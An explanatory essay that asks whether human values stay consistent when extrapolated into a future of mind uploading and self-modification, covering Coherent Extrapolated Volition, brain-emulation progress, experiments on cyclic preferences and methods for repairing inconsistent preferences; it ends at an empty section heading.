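# Whether human values can be consistently extrapolated into a future with mind uploading and self-modification

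## The argument and the terms it uses

Mind uploading would mean running a particular person's mind on a computer by emulating their brain. Nobody has done this to a human. It matters to the theory of value because human values developed among minds that nobody could copy, merge or edit at will, and much of what people care about in each other seems to presuppose those limits. The question is whether those values would still be consistent with each other if someone carefully worked them out for a world with uploads, and whether people alive today would recognise the result as their own.

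Suppose a woman with a fatal illness wants to go on living, and a clinic offers to upload her. Its technicians will preserve her brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, image every slice and build a working model from the images. The person who wakes up in the computer will remember her life and answer to her name. The clinic can move that person to new hardware when the old hardware wears out. It can also start a second copy, pause one or both, delete one, or remove the fear of death that brought her to the clinic.

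Whether the offer gives her what she wants depends on what she means by surviving. She has never had to say more exactly, because she has only ever had one body and one future. With two copies running, she may have survived twice, once, or not at all. If the clinic deletes one of them after an afternoon, perhaps somebody has died, or perhaps she has only lost an afternoon. The edit makes the question harder, because an upload without the fear of death may not mind being deleted, and then there may be no wish left to satisfy or frustrate.

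### Terms

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways to upload a mind. Surgeons might gradually replace parts of the brain, or technicians might scan it and load the result into a computer. He thought either method would probably end in an enhanced nonbiological system, so in his account uploading and self-modification arrive more or less together.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there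 is none. Something similar should hold for values. The language model could repeat what the diarist wrote about wanting to live, while an emulation would want to live for the diarist's reasons and could change its mind in the way the diarist would have.

A substrate-independent mind is one that could run on different physical hardware. Uploading presupposes that human minds are substrate-independent. If they are, people could copy, pause and delete uploaded minds as they do other data. Merging two minds that have lived apart for a while would be much harder, and it is less clear what "merging" would mean.

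Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own abilities, desires or values. People already do this a little when they break a habit or take mood-altering drugs. An upload could in principle do it directly and quickly, and might be able to try the change on a copy first.

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Saving the sister's life is the terminal value. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental value, and the person would no longer want to do it if the drug were going to harm her. The distinction matters for uploads because a person can apply an instrumental value to a new case by asking whether it would still serve its purpose. If the woman in the clinic wants to live so that she can finish a book, she can ask whether an upload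 could finish it. If she wants to live for its own sake, she has no further purpose to check the upload against.

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's principles and judgements fit each other, and further reflection changes neither. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, presents the method as an answer to the worry that people's initial moral judgements reflect accidents of their history and personality. Suppose the woman holds the principle that she survives wherever her memories continue, but also judges that a second copy in the next room would not be her. These conflict, so she has to revise something. She might weaken the principle or drop the judgement, and then she has to check whether the change conflicts with her other beliefs.

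### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Extrapolation here means working out what a person or group would value under stated changes, such as more knowledge or more time to think. The best-known proposal for doing this on a large scale is Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). In a paper of the same name, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on CEV.

He starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that one of them holds. Fred guesses box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but there is an obvious sense in which he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in that sense his volition. CEV takes the same step for humanity as a whole. It asks what people would wish for on these conditions:

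- They knew more, as Fred would if someone told him where the diamond was.
- They thought faster. Somebody with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple one. The condition also covers thinking better, including thinking with more neurons.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and gives public-spirited reasons for it. In fact he hates Steve, while believing that hatred never justifies killing and hoping to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified, so the killing is no part of his volition.
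- They had grown up farther together. The extrapolation has to model people arguing with and influencing one another, since that is how they would actually have developed.
- Their wishes converged and cohered. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI leaves options open. Where wishes conflict, strength counts as well as numbers: a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.
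- The procedure was itself one they would want. People's own views about which of their desires should count go into the calculation, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky added three measures of how an extrapolation can go badly and called them ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if you brought one and complain if you did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree with the wish, at medium distance they would need a long education first, and at long distance they would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

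As distance grows, an extrapolated wish weakens much faster as a recommendation than as a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake for reasons nobody alive today can understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle get too high, the AI must not guess. If humanity is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt has to "fail visibly and safely".

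Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants a superintelligence to do, and the answer might be something other than CEV. He wanted to prevent programmers from writing a few moral principles into an AI, getting one wrong and leaving no way to correct it. That outcome is a form of lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it. He also wanted to leave room for moral growth and to give the programmers no more say than anyone else. He was not confident in the details. In the same document, he treats some of his rules on influence, including the cheesecake rule, as optional, and he acknowledged that he might abandon the whole idea within a year.

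Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page, gives a shorter definition. The AI would do what people now alive would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had "better self-control or self-modification ability". It would act on these wishes to the extent that most people, extrapolated this way, would predictably share them. This version omits the condition about growing up together. The page also presents CEV as a target for a later AI, after an earlier, more limited one has dealt with immediate dangers.

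Because the definition includes a phrase about self-modification, a CEV calculation would have to consult imagined people who can edit themselves, even if nobody ever built an upload. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a self ought to control which others. It also gives self-editing as a reason not to simply forecast what civilisation will believe in a thousand years, since by then everyone might have tinkered with their brains and ended up in accidental bliss. The procedure therefore has to count some self-modification as improvement and some as mishap. Arbital suggests learning facts, weighing more arguments and understanding oneself better as valid directions of change, but it is hard to say whether removing the fear of death belongs under any of them.

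In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky suspected that if people modified themselves routinely, they would treat a regret they could predict feeling after a modification just as they treat Fred's regret about the box. A wish that now requires a medium-distance extrapolation would then require a short one. Distance therefore depends partly on what technology people are used to, which makes it harder to use distance to judge whether an extrapolation has gone too far.

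### The argument

The argument against a recognisable result comes out of online discussion among people who know CEV well. It has five steps:

1. A person's present values are inconsistent.
2. Ordinary life mostly hides this.
3. Copying, merging and stronger reasoning would expose it, and would do so all the time.
4. Once the conflicts are exposed, some of the values will give way and others will survive.
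5. So the values that an extrapolation returns may not be ones the person would now recognise as theirs.

A person's values are inconsistent, in the sense used here, if no ranking of the possible outcomes fits them, even in principle. Values can compete without being inconsistent, since someone who wants both a demanding career and long holidays can still rank the possible mixtures. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and cites behavioural economics experiments that find circular preferences like these. The experiments show inconsistency in small choices, but not that a person's deepest commitments are inconsistent. Still, defenders of CEV can hardly reject the first premise, since Yudkowsky himself holds that any given human is inconsistent under reflection.

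The clinic example shows the second premise most clearly. The woman believes that she survives if someone wakes up with her memories, and also that there can only be one of her. Every morning of her life exactly one person has woken up with her memories, so the two beliefs have never conflicted. *Technology will destroy human nature* presents the related idea that technology can damage something people hold dear by removing a constraint that was essential to it. On that view, the limits not only hide a conflict but also help make the valued thing possible. If that is right, removing them could threaten even perfectly consistent values.

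In the third premise, conflicts can be exposed by new cases, which uploading would provide, or by better reasoning. A person who draws few conclusions from their beliefs can hold a contradiction for a lifetime without noticing it, but would soon find it if they followed every implication. Better reasoning doesn't require uploading and is an explicit part of CEV, so preventing uploading would not by itself keep the conflicts out of a CEV calculation.

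The implications of the fourth premise are less clear. A contradiction forces some change, but a person might resolve it by making an exception or ranking one value above another, without abandoning either outright. People may also be much surer of some values than of others, and may already have a fair idea which would not last. The argument works only if the losses are large or central, and inconsistency alone does not establish that.

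The conclusion depends on this. The woman will probably recognise what remains if she gives up only the belief that there can be just one of her, but she may not if she stops caring whether she survives. Even if she doesn't recognise it, that doesn't prove anything has gone wrong. Yudkowsky makes Fred an islander who has never heard of AI, and asks whether he would recognise the later Freds who had learned so much and rejected so many of the islanders' beliefs. Those later Freds may just be better informed. An unrecognisable result could come from learning or from value loss, in which something now valued disappears from what later people value or from the world they make. The five steps give no way to tell which has happened.

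People who find the argument persuasive disagree about the main problem. Some think the end point may be too far from people's current values, while others think the process may be chaotic and have several end points. They also disagree about whether to respond by giving up some values or by forbidding uploads.

### How far brain emulation has come

Human uploading is a long way off, and most attention currently goes to the fruit fly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded one, and showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself, turned towards a smell and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that the company had not released the new part, the link to a body. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026)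 explains which parts of the brain model came from a real fly. The wiring and the number of contacts between cells came from a map of 139,255 neurons. Software predicted the chemical type of each connection from images, and every neuron got the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When researchers tested the model's predictions on living flies, only some held. The map also doesn't record how connections change with learning, which is a serious gap here because a mind that cannot learn could hardly revise its values. In September 2026, after ten years of work, Janelia, Cambridge and Google published a second map, covering about 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a graduate student had a model of it flying in Minecraft two days later. Work on human brains is far behind. Zanichelli and colleagues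 put the largest piece imaged in synaptic detail at about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread, and they found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once with single-cell precision. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main bottleneck and holds that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects emulation of a human brain in the next few decades, and rules it out in the next few years.

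### What an extrapolation has to do

Working out human values for a world with uploads involves at least six tasks, each of which can fail on its own. Some failure is tolerable. Arbital's rule is that the AI should leave a matter alone where people's extrapolated wishes do not cohere, and that if they cohere nowhere, somebody has probably chosen a silly way of interpreting what people want. Consistency is also a separate test from recognisability, since a set of values could be perfectly consistent and still seem to the woman in the clinic to be someone else's.

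1. Repair the contradictions. Success would be a set of values that someone can rank or satisfy together, reached by changes the person accepts once they see the conflict. The repair should not depend on accidents of presentation. If the pizza eater settles on onions after one explanation of circular preferences and on mushrooms after another, the contradiction has gone but the result is arbitrary.

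2. Test the values on new cases. The woman needs a verdict on the second copy and on the deletion after an afternoon. "It makes no difference to me" would count as a verdict. Having no idea would not, and neither would an answer that flips when someone describes the same case in other words.

3. Translate values whose terms no longer apply. If a better picture of the world contains no such thing as "the one person who is me", a value stated in those terms has lost its object. This is an ontological crisis. A successful translation would agree with the old value wherever there is one body to a person, and would extend it to the remaining cases for some reason that the person can see the point of.

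4. Reflect until the values settle. The result should be a reflective equilibrium, and the person should be able to follow the steps that led there. It should also not matter much which argument they happened to hear first. If there are several equilibria, success might still be possible where they agree.

5. Allow for self-modification. After the clinic removes her fear of death, the woman may well approve of the removal, but the edit could have produced the approval too. So approval afterwards cannot be the test, or at any rate not the whole of it. Success would be a way of telling changes that the earlier person would have authorised from value drift, which is gradual change that the earlier self did not choose or would not have endorsed.

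6. Combine people and their copies. CEV weighs the wishes of many people, which is straightforward to describe while everyone is one person. If the woman runs a thousand copies of herself, a simple headcount gives her a thousand votes, and a rule of one vote per original may wrong copies who have since lived quite different lives. An acceptable rule would give nobody a reason to copy themselves for influence, and would still count each mind that has come to want something of its own.

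## Finding and repairing contradictions in present values

Repairing contradictions is the first of the six tasks. People could try it today on the values they already have, without any new technology. The first difficulty is finding the contradictions. People use the word "inconsistent" for at least four different things, and a repair that suits one can do harm when applied to another.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

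The clearest contradiction is a cyclic preference. Arbital gives the example of a man who, whichever pizza he gets, would rather have another. A single cycle is only weak evidence that someone's values conflict, though. If a person compares three options two at a time, there are eight possible sets of answers. *Measurements of Rationality*, a study of how people process information when they choose, lists the six that fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles. Someone who answered by tossing coins would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

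Answers can also change with the wording or order of the questions. A patient may accept an operation when the surgeon says nine patients in ten survive it, and refuse when the surgeon says one in ten dies. He may have two conflicting preferences, or a single preference that one of the wordings obscures, or he may have had no preference until somebody asked.

Principles can clash with judgements about particular cases. *Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on whether anyone can state human values apart from the people who hold them, gives an example. Most people see no mistake in having sex with contraception, although the desire for sex evolved because it led to children. That suggests the principle that what counts is what people like, regardless of why they evolved to like it. But under the same principle, the taste for fat, sugar and salt also counts, and so does the pleasure that, according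 to the essay, men naturally take in hitting strangers with sticks. Few people want to protect that pleasure. The woman in the clinic has the same kind of contradiction in her beliefs about survival.

Trade-offs, such as the one between a demanding career and long holidays, are the fourth thing that people call inconsistency, but they are hard choices rather than contradictions in the sense used here. For example, Heylighen (2026) writes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a shopper's criteria are often inconsistent because the more sustainable product may be less safe or less elegant.

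Some apparent cycles also disappear when we describe the options fully. *Consistencies as meta preferences* mentions a person who keeps paying for taxis between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose and always ends up back where they started. If they live in Berkeley, work in San Francisco and spend weekends in San Jose, their preferences are consistent, because being in San Francisco on a Monday morning and being in San Jose on a Saturday are different options. Wanting lunch before eating it but not afterwards is consistent for the same reason.

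This move needs a limit. The pizza eater could also escape his cycle by claiming that "mushroom when the alternative was onion" and "mushroom when the alternative was pineapple" are different meals. If every difference in circumstances may count, nobody has ever contradicted themselves. Whoever does the repair therefore has to make a value judgement about which differences a person could sensibly care about.

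### What experiments have found

The best-known experiment on cyclic preferences is in the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which reported "consistent and predictable intransitivities" under particular conditions. Tversky showed each participant all ten possible pairs of five gambles, 20 times per pair, with other questions in between. Participants had to pick one gamble each time, even if they had no preference. Since people often chose differently on different occasions, Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this measure, someone's preferences were cyclic if, for example, they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

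A simple rule of thumb could produce contradictory preferences. Suppose that each gamble in a series pays slightly more than the next but is slightly less likely to win. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will choose the higher payoff between any two neighbouring gambles. But between the first and last gambles, the difference in the odds is too large to ignore, so they will choose the safer one.

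Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that Tversky's way of counting cannot separate a contradiction from a change of mind. They imagine a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. By Tversky's test her preferences are cyclic. In fact she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings:

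- On Mondays the order of closeness is alumni centre, library, coffee shop.
- On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre.
- On Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library.

On every single day she has a perfectly good ranking. Only the totals go round in a circle.

Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore used a different test. They assumed that a person has some ranking at every moment, that the ranking may vary, and that each choice follows the ranking of the moment. This puts a limit on the choice frequencies. If P(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y, then for any three options

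P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

For Jim's adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, exactly 1, so she passes. Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices all fit a single ranking, but he fails because his sum is 1.1. He can rank the coffee shop above the alumni centre only on days when he also ranks the library above the alumni centre or the coffee shop above the library, and each of those happens at most 10% of the time. He should therefore choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, rather than 70%.

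Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and applied this test to many sets of human and animal choices. They found violations about as often as chance would produce them in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. In some of those experiments, the researchers had picked options to provoke cycles. A later paper, *Risky decision making*, reports that several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment did not find his pattern. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also treats violations as fairly rare, and adds that they can appear when one test mixes different motivations.

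Not everyone accepts this. A group led by Kalenscher looked for signs of cyclic preferences in the brain, and sorted its participants with a numerical index of intransitivity. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) replied in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* that the index did not rest on any model of how people choose, and reclassified the participants. More recently, economists reanalysed Kalenscher's data and one other dataset using response times, which let them infer preferences without assuming a particular model of how choices vary. They report real cycles in both. The mixture test is also lenient in one respect, since it allows a person any number of rankings in any proportions. Passing it shows only that a person's choices could have come from changing rankings, not that they did.

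Preferences can be unstable without being contradictory. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* is a study of people with an injury to a part of the brain behind the forehead. They chose between five items, seeing each of the ten possible pairs 15 times. The study found that their preferences shifted more than usual, but from one consistent ranking to another.

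Someone like this would still be difficult to extrapolate. Jim's adviser changes her ranking for a reason that anyone can add to the description. If a person's rankings change for no such reason, the extrapolation has to pick one moment or combine several, and combining them by majority would create a cycle that the person never had at any moment. A cycle can also arise within a single moment. If three criteria for choosing a flat, such as rent, light and distance from work, each put the flats in a different one of the adviser's three orders, then each flat beats the next on two of the three criteria, and the last beats the first.

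There is stronger evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews experiments in which people both chose between gambles and put a value on them, and quite often chose the gamble they valued less. Say someone chooses a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but prices the likely gamble at £4 and the unlikely one at £5. If the prices are accurate, their preferences form a cycle, because the unlikely gamble is as good as £5, which is better than £4, which is as good as the likely gamble, which they preferred to the unlikely one. Alternatively, choosing and pricing may bring out different answers, in which case there may be no single preference underneath. An AI that interviewed people about their wishes could get one set of values by asking what they would choose and another by asking what they would pay.

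The first premise of the argument against a recognisable result is that people's present values are inconsistent. Cyclic choice therefore gives this premise rather little support, and preference reversals and clashes between principles support it better.

### Telling an error from a value

To remove a contradiction by treating one of the conflicting preferences as a mistake, an observer needs some way to tell a person's mistakes from their values. Watching what the person does is not enough. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

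One model of a person has two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1 by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the evidence when p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual behaviour.

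The first theorem is that for any reward function, some planner makes it fit the policy π. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π regardless of the reward function it receives.

Take a man who always orders onion pizza. At least three explanations fit:

- He wants onion, and he always picks what he wants most.
- He wants to avoid onion, and he always picks what he wants least.
- He wants nothing in particular, and orders onion from a fixed habit.

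All three predict the same order from every menu, so no further observation will distinguish them. But what would help him depends on which is true. Under the first he should get onion, under the second he should get anything else, and under the third it makes no difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out the second and third explanations, silly as they seem, by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Changing "wants most" to "wants least" and reversing every score adds almost nothing to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The same change turns a realistic account of a person, biases included, into one of similar length in which they want the exact opposite. The realistic account also has to describe those biases, so once the behaviour itself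 is given, it takes a longer program than "he acts from habit". Choosing short explanations therefore tends to favour the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann's claim has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages but admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

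An observer who acts on a guess can go badly wrong. The paper measures this by regret, which is how much worse the chosen course of action does than the best one, by the person's own standards. An observer who knows nothing about the planner cannot guarantee low regret. Whatever course they choose, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the regret at least half the largest possible.

The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that no amount of observation could supply. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say and know what they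 want.

The inference can work with suitable assumptions. Many people would take £50 today over £60 tomorrow, but would rather have £60 in 31 days than £50 in 30. A month later, they reverse their choice. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports that Evans and colleagues could infer what such an agent wanted by modelling this kind of impatience as an error, and that their estimates resembled those that people made. But someone has to decide that the impatience is an error, and a person who simply cares a great deal about today might disagree.

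*Ethics is not geometry* retells a possibly true story about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured. His students decided to look interested when he moved to the left and bored when he moved to the right, and by the end of term he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner without having noticed. He may have acquired a bias towards the left, or he may have been satisfying a preference for attentive students. If he kept doing it with a new class the next term, the preference may have turned into a bias at some point. The essay concludes that there is no right answer as to which it was, and that the same is true of much of what people do.

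That goes further than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes, which leaves open whether some assumptions are better than others. Everyone would read the onion orders the same way, and the Fred who wanted the diamond would agree at once that choosing the wrong box was a mistake. The assumptions become contentious when people disagree about whether something is a mistake, as they may about impatience or the fear of death. A repair would change a person most in these cases.

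### A worked repair

Suppose the pizza eater's cycle is real and stable, and none of his three preferences is an error. Suppose also that each preference has a strength, which could be the number of cents he would pay to swap one pizza for the other. He prefers onion to pineapple with strength 3, pineapple to mushroom with strength 2, and mushroom to onion with strength 1.

A consistent set of values would give each pizza a utility, u, such that

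u(onion) − u(pineapple) = 3

u(pineapple) − u(mushroom) = 2

u(mushroom) − u(onion) = 1.

No such numbers exist. The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides add up to 6.

One repair is to find the utilities that come closest to satisfying all the equations. The least-squares method does this by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. Only differences between utilities matter, so we can choose the three utilities to add up to zero. If every option has been compared with every other, an option's utility is then the sum of its winning margins minus the sum of its losing margins, divided by the number of options. Onion wins by 3 and loses by 1, so its utility is 2/3. Pineapple wins by 2 and loses by 3, and mushroom wins by 1 and loses by 2, so each has a utility of −1/3.

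In the repaired values, onion comes first and pineapple and mushroom tie, though pineapple used to beat mushroom by 2. Onion now beats pineapple by 1 instead of 3, and it beats mushroom by 1, where mushroom used to beat onion by 1. Each of the three preferences has changed by 2, so the squared changes add up to 12. The original squared strengths were 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, so the method has discarded 12 of the 14 units.

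In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed this approach for data such as film ratings and links between web pages. They use the size of the part that the method discards to judge how far to trust the ranking. The ranking accounts for most of the data when that part is small, but if it is large, the data are so full of cycles that no reasonable ranking exists. By that standard, the pizza eater should not rely on his new utilities, because six sevenths of the squared strength in his preferences was cyclic.

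A different repair is to drop his weakest preference, for mushroom over onion, which leaves the ranking onion, pineapple, mushroom. Someone who didn't know the strengths might instead look for the rankings that need the fewest changes, or apply least squares as though all three preferences were equally strong. The results differ:

| Repair | Result | What happens to his preferences |
|---|---|---|
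| Least squares, using the strengths | Onion first, pineapple and mushroom tied | One reversed, one turned into a tie, one weakened |
| Drop the weakest preference | Onion, pineapple, mushroom | One reversed |
| Fewest changes, ignoring strengths | Three rankings, each with a different pizza first | One reversed in each ranking |
| Least squares, ignoring strengths | All three tied | All turned into ties |

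Dropping the weakest preference keeps two of the three. But if those two keep their full strength, he must now prefer onion to mushroom by 5, when he used to prefer mushroom to onion by 1. This changes that comparison by 6, or 36 when squared, against a total of 12 for the least-squares repair. Dropping the weakest preference is therefore the gentler method if we count the preferences kept, but not if we add up the squared changes in strength. The three preferences don't determine which measure to use, so what he loses depends on which method we choose.

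Contradictory preferences become harder to repair as the number of options grows. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* covers every possible pattern of preferences among five options, about 33.5 million of them, including patterns with gaps. Fewer than 10% have a single ranking that needs the fewest changes, and on average about nine rankings tie for the fewest. Finding these rankings is also NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast on every case as the number of options grows. Least squares is quick and gives one answer, if options are allowed to tie within the ranking.

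Neither method reliably preserves the consistent parts of someone's preferences. A person might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but inconsistent preferences about food as a whole. They would presumably want a repair to keep their ranking of fruits. In the survey of five options, the method of fewest changes left every consistent group of this kind intact in 80% of patterns, and least squares did so in 87.5%. In a sample of patterns with ten options, least squares did so in only a third, even counting ties as preserved preferences. These patterns are arbitrary combinations, and real people's preferences are surely more orderly, so the results show that a repair can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it would for a person. niplav (2023), summarising a comparison of repair methods on seven criteria, found that two of the criteria were incompatible,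 so no method could satisfy all seven.

Contradictions are sometimes confined to small groups of options. Jiang and colleagues describe gourmets who cannot agree on a ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all put the second group above the first. Their method can split the discarded part into small loops among a few options and large loops that run through many. If nearly all of it lies in small loops, the broad ranking is sound and only the fine details are unreliable. An extrapolation could use such values for most purposes, as it could those of a person who has no settled order among several good lives but ranks all of them above an early death.

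Another option is to ask the pizza eater which repair he prefers. The discussion under niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* includes the point that a repair should draw on people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) and not simply take the easiest route. One suggestion there is to weight some changes more heavily, so that deleting a preference might count as 1.5 times as bad as adding one. If the pizza eater looks at the table and says that he never much cared about mushroom over onion, he gives a reason to drop that preference that no formula could have supplied, and dropping it meets the requirement that he accept the change once he sees the conflict. However, he may answer differently if he reads the table in a different order, and his meta-preferences may also conflict, in which case the same problem returns one level up.

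### Whether values have to be consistent

The usual argument for repairing a cycle is the money pump. The pizza eater starts with a mushroom pizza. A trader offers to swap it for pineapple for 2 cents, then onion for 3, and then mushroom again for 1, each the most he is willing to pay. He ends up with the pizza he started with and 6 cents less, and the trader can repeat the trades. His loss equals the amount by which his three equations failed to add up. Once he has consistent utilities, the differences around any loop add up to zero, so the trader can't profit this way.

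He could protect himself without changing his preferences by remembering the earlier trades and refusing the last one. Defenders of the argument can answer that he then stops acting on his preference for mushroom over onion, so in practice he has repaired the cycle at its weakest point. They can also point out that the losses don't require a cunning trader. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of a gambling addict whose cyclic preference predictably loses him money at the casino, although he cares about money in the rest of his life.

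A more technical dispute concerns theorems that people often cite to show that any sufficiently capable agent must act as if it had a utility function. The most famous is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
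- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If an agent meets all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Critics object that this result applies only to agents who meet the conditions and doesn't show that a capable agent has to meet them. Maximising a utility function keeps an agent safe from money pumps, but it doesn't follow that every agent safe from them maximises one.

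The gap seems widest for completeness. Suppose someone can save either a painting or her mother's letters from a fire, and has no preference between them. She isn't indifferent either, because finding £10 tucked behind the painting would not settle the matter. If she has the painting and the £10, a trader might offer her the letters for both, and then offer her the painting alone for the letters. Neither swap seems to leave her worse off, so she accepts both and loses £10. But she can keep her incomplete preferences without being exploited if she never accepts something worse than what she has already given up. She needs some such rule, because if she chose at random whenever she had no preference, a patient trader would still profit on average.

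Critics also object that maximising utility rules out no behaviour unless someone restricts what the utility can depend on. The taxi passenger who goes in circles has a consistent utility function if it can depend on the day of the week. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations uses a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Every possible agent perfectly maximises a function of this kind, and it provides no guidance on how to live.

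Some defenders reply by making coherence relative to an observer. An agent is coherent to those in a position to trade with it if none of them can find a series of trades that leaves it worse off, whatever axioms it breaks. The defenders add that coherence comes in degrees. People are more coherent than mice, and they sometimes become more coherent by thinking something through. This is a reasonable account of why people bother to sort out their values, but it gives up some of the precision that made the theorems attractive. Having a utility function has an exact meaning, but there is no agreed scale for being "more coherent", so the two sides cannot say how coherent CEV would have to make a person.

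A more practical reason to want consistency in an extrapolation is that something has to act on the result. An AI ordering for the pizza eater has to choose one of the pizzas. It could copy his choices, cycle included, and if he is content, it isn't obvious what would be wrong with that. But if he gives it conflicting instructions, it needs some basis for deciding which to follow. Alternatively, the AI could leave the contradiction alone and make only changes that are improvements on every consistent version of his preferences. No swap between the three pizzas qualifies, because the three rankings that need the fewest changes disagree about every pair. A larger slice of whichever pizza he has probably would. This approach resembles CEV's rule for disagreements between people and has the same drawback, which is that it may leave the AI with very little to do.

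Heylighen rejects the demand for consistency more directly. He argues that in living things inconsistent values are "not a bug, but a feature". He says evolution gave organisms many partly independent mechanisms, such as taste, pain, fear and social feeling, rather than one measure of success to maximise. Each mechanism responds to some part of the situation. People eat freely when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. An animal approaches food despite its fear until a twig cracks, and then the fear takes over and it runs. Because the mechanisms keep each other in check, no single one can push behaviour to an extreme. He adds that nobody could calculate a complete utility function for the real world. Even chess, with about 30 moves available at each of about 60 turns, has more possible sequences than there are particles in the universe.

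His examples are mostly trade-offs that change with the circumstances, so they do not defend cycles. Eating when hungry and dieting when full is consistent once hunger is part of the description, and so is running from a cracking twig. His point about calculation is stronger, because a mind with limited time has to rely on partial rules, which will sometimes contradict each other. This explains why people have contradictions, but it does not show that the contradictions do any good. An AI with far more time to think might keep the benefits of the rules and remove some of the conflicts.

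Heylighen's argument does count against careless repairs. Someone who watched the animal feed undisturbed for a hundred days might conclude that its fear was a weak preference in conflict with a strong one, and delete the fear to make the animal consistent. The animal would then fail to flee when danger came. A better repair would keep both preferences and record when each applies. For a person's values, that means finding out what a preference is for and when it would matter before deciding to drop it.

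## Testing values on copied, merged and deleted minds

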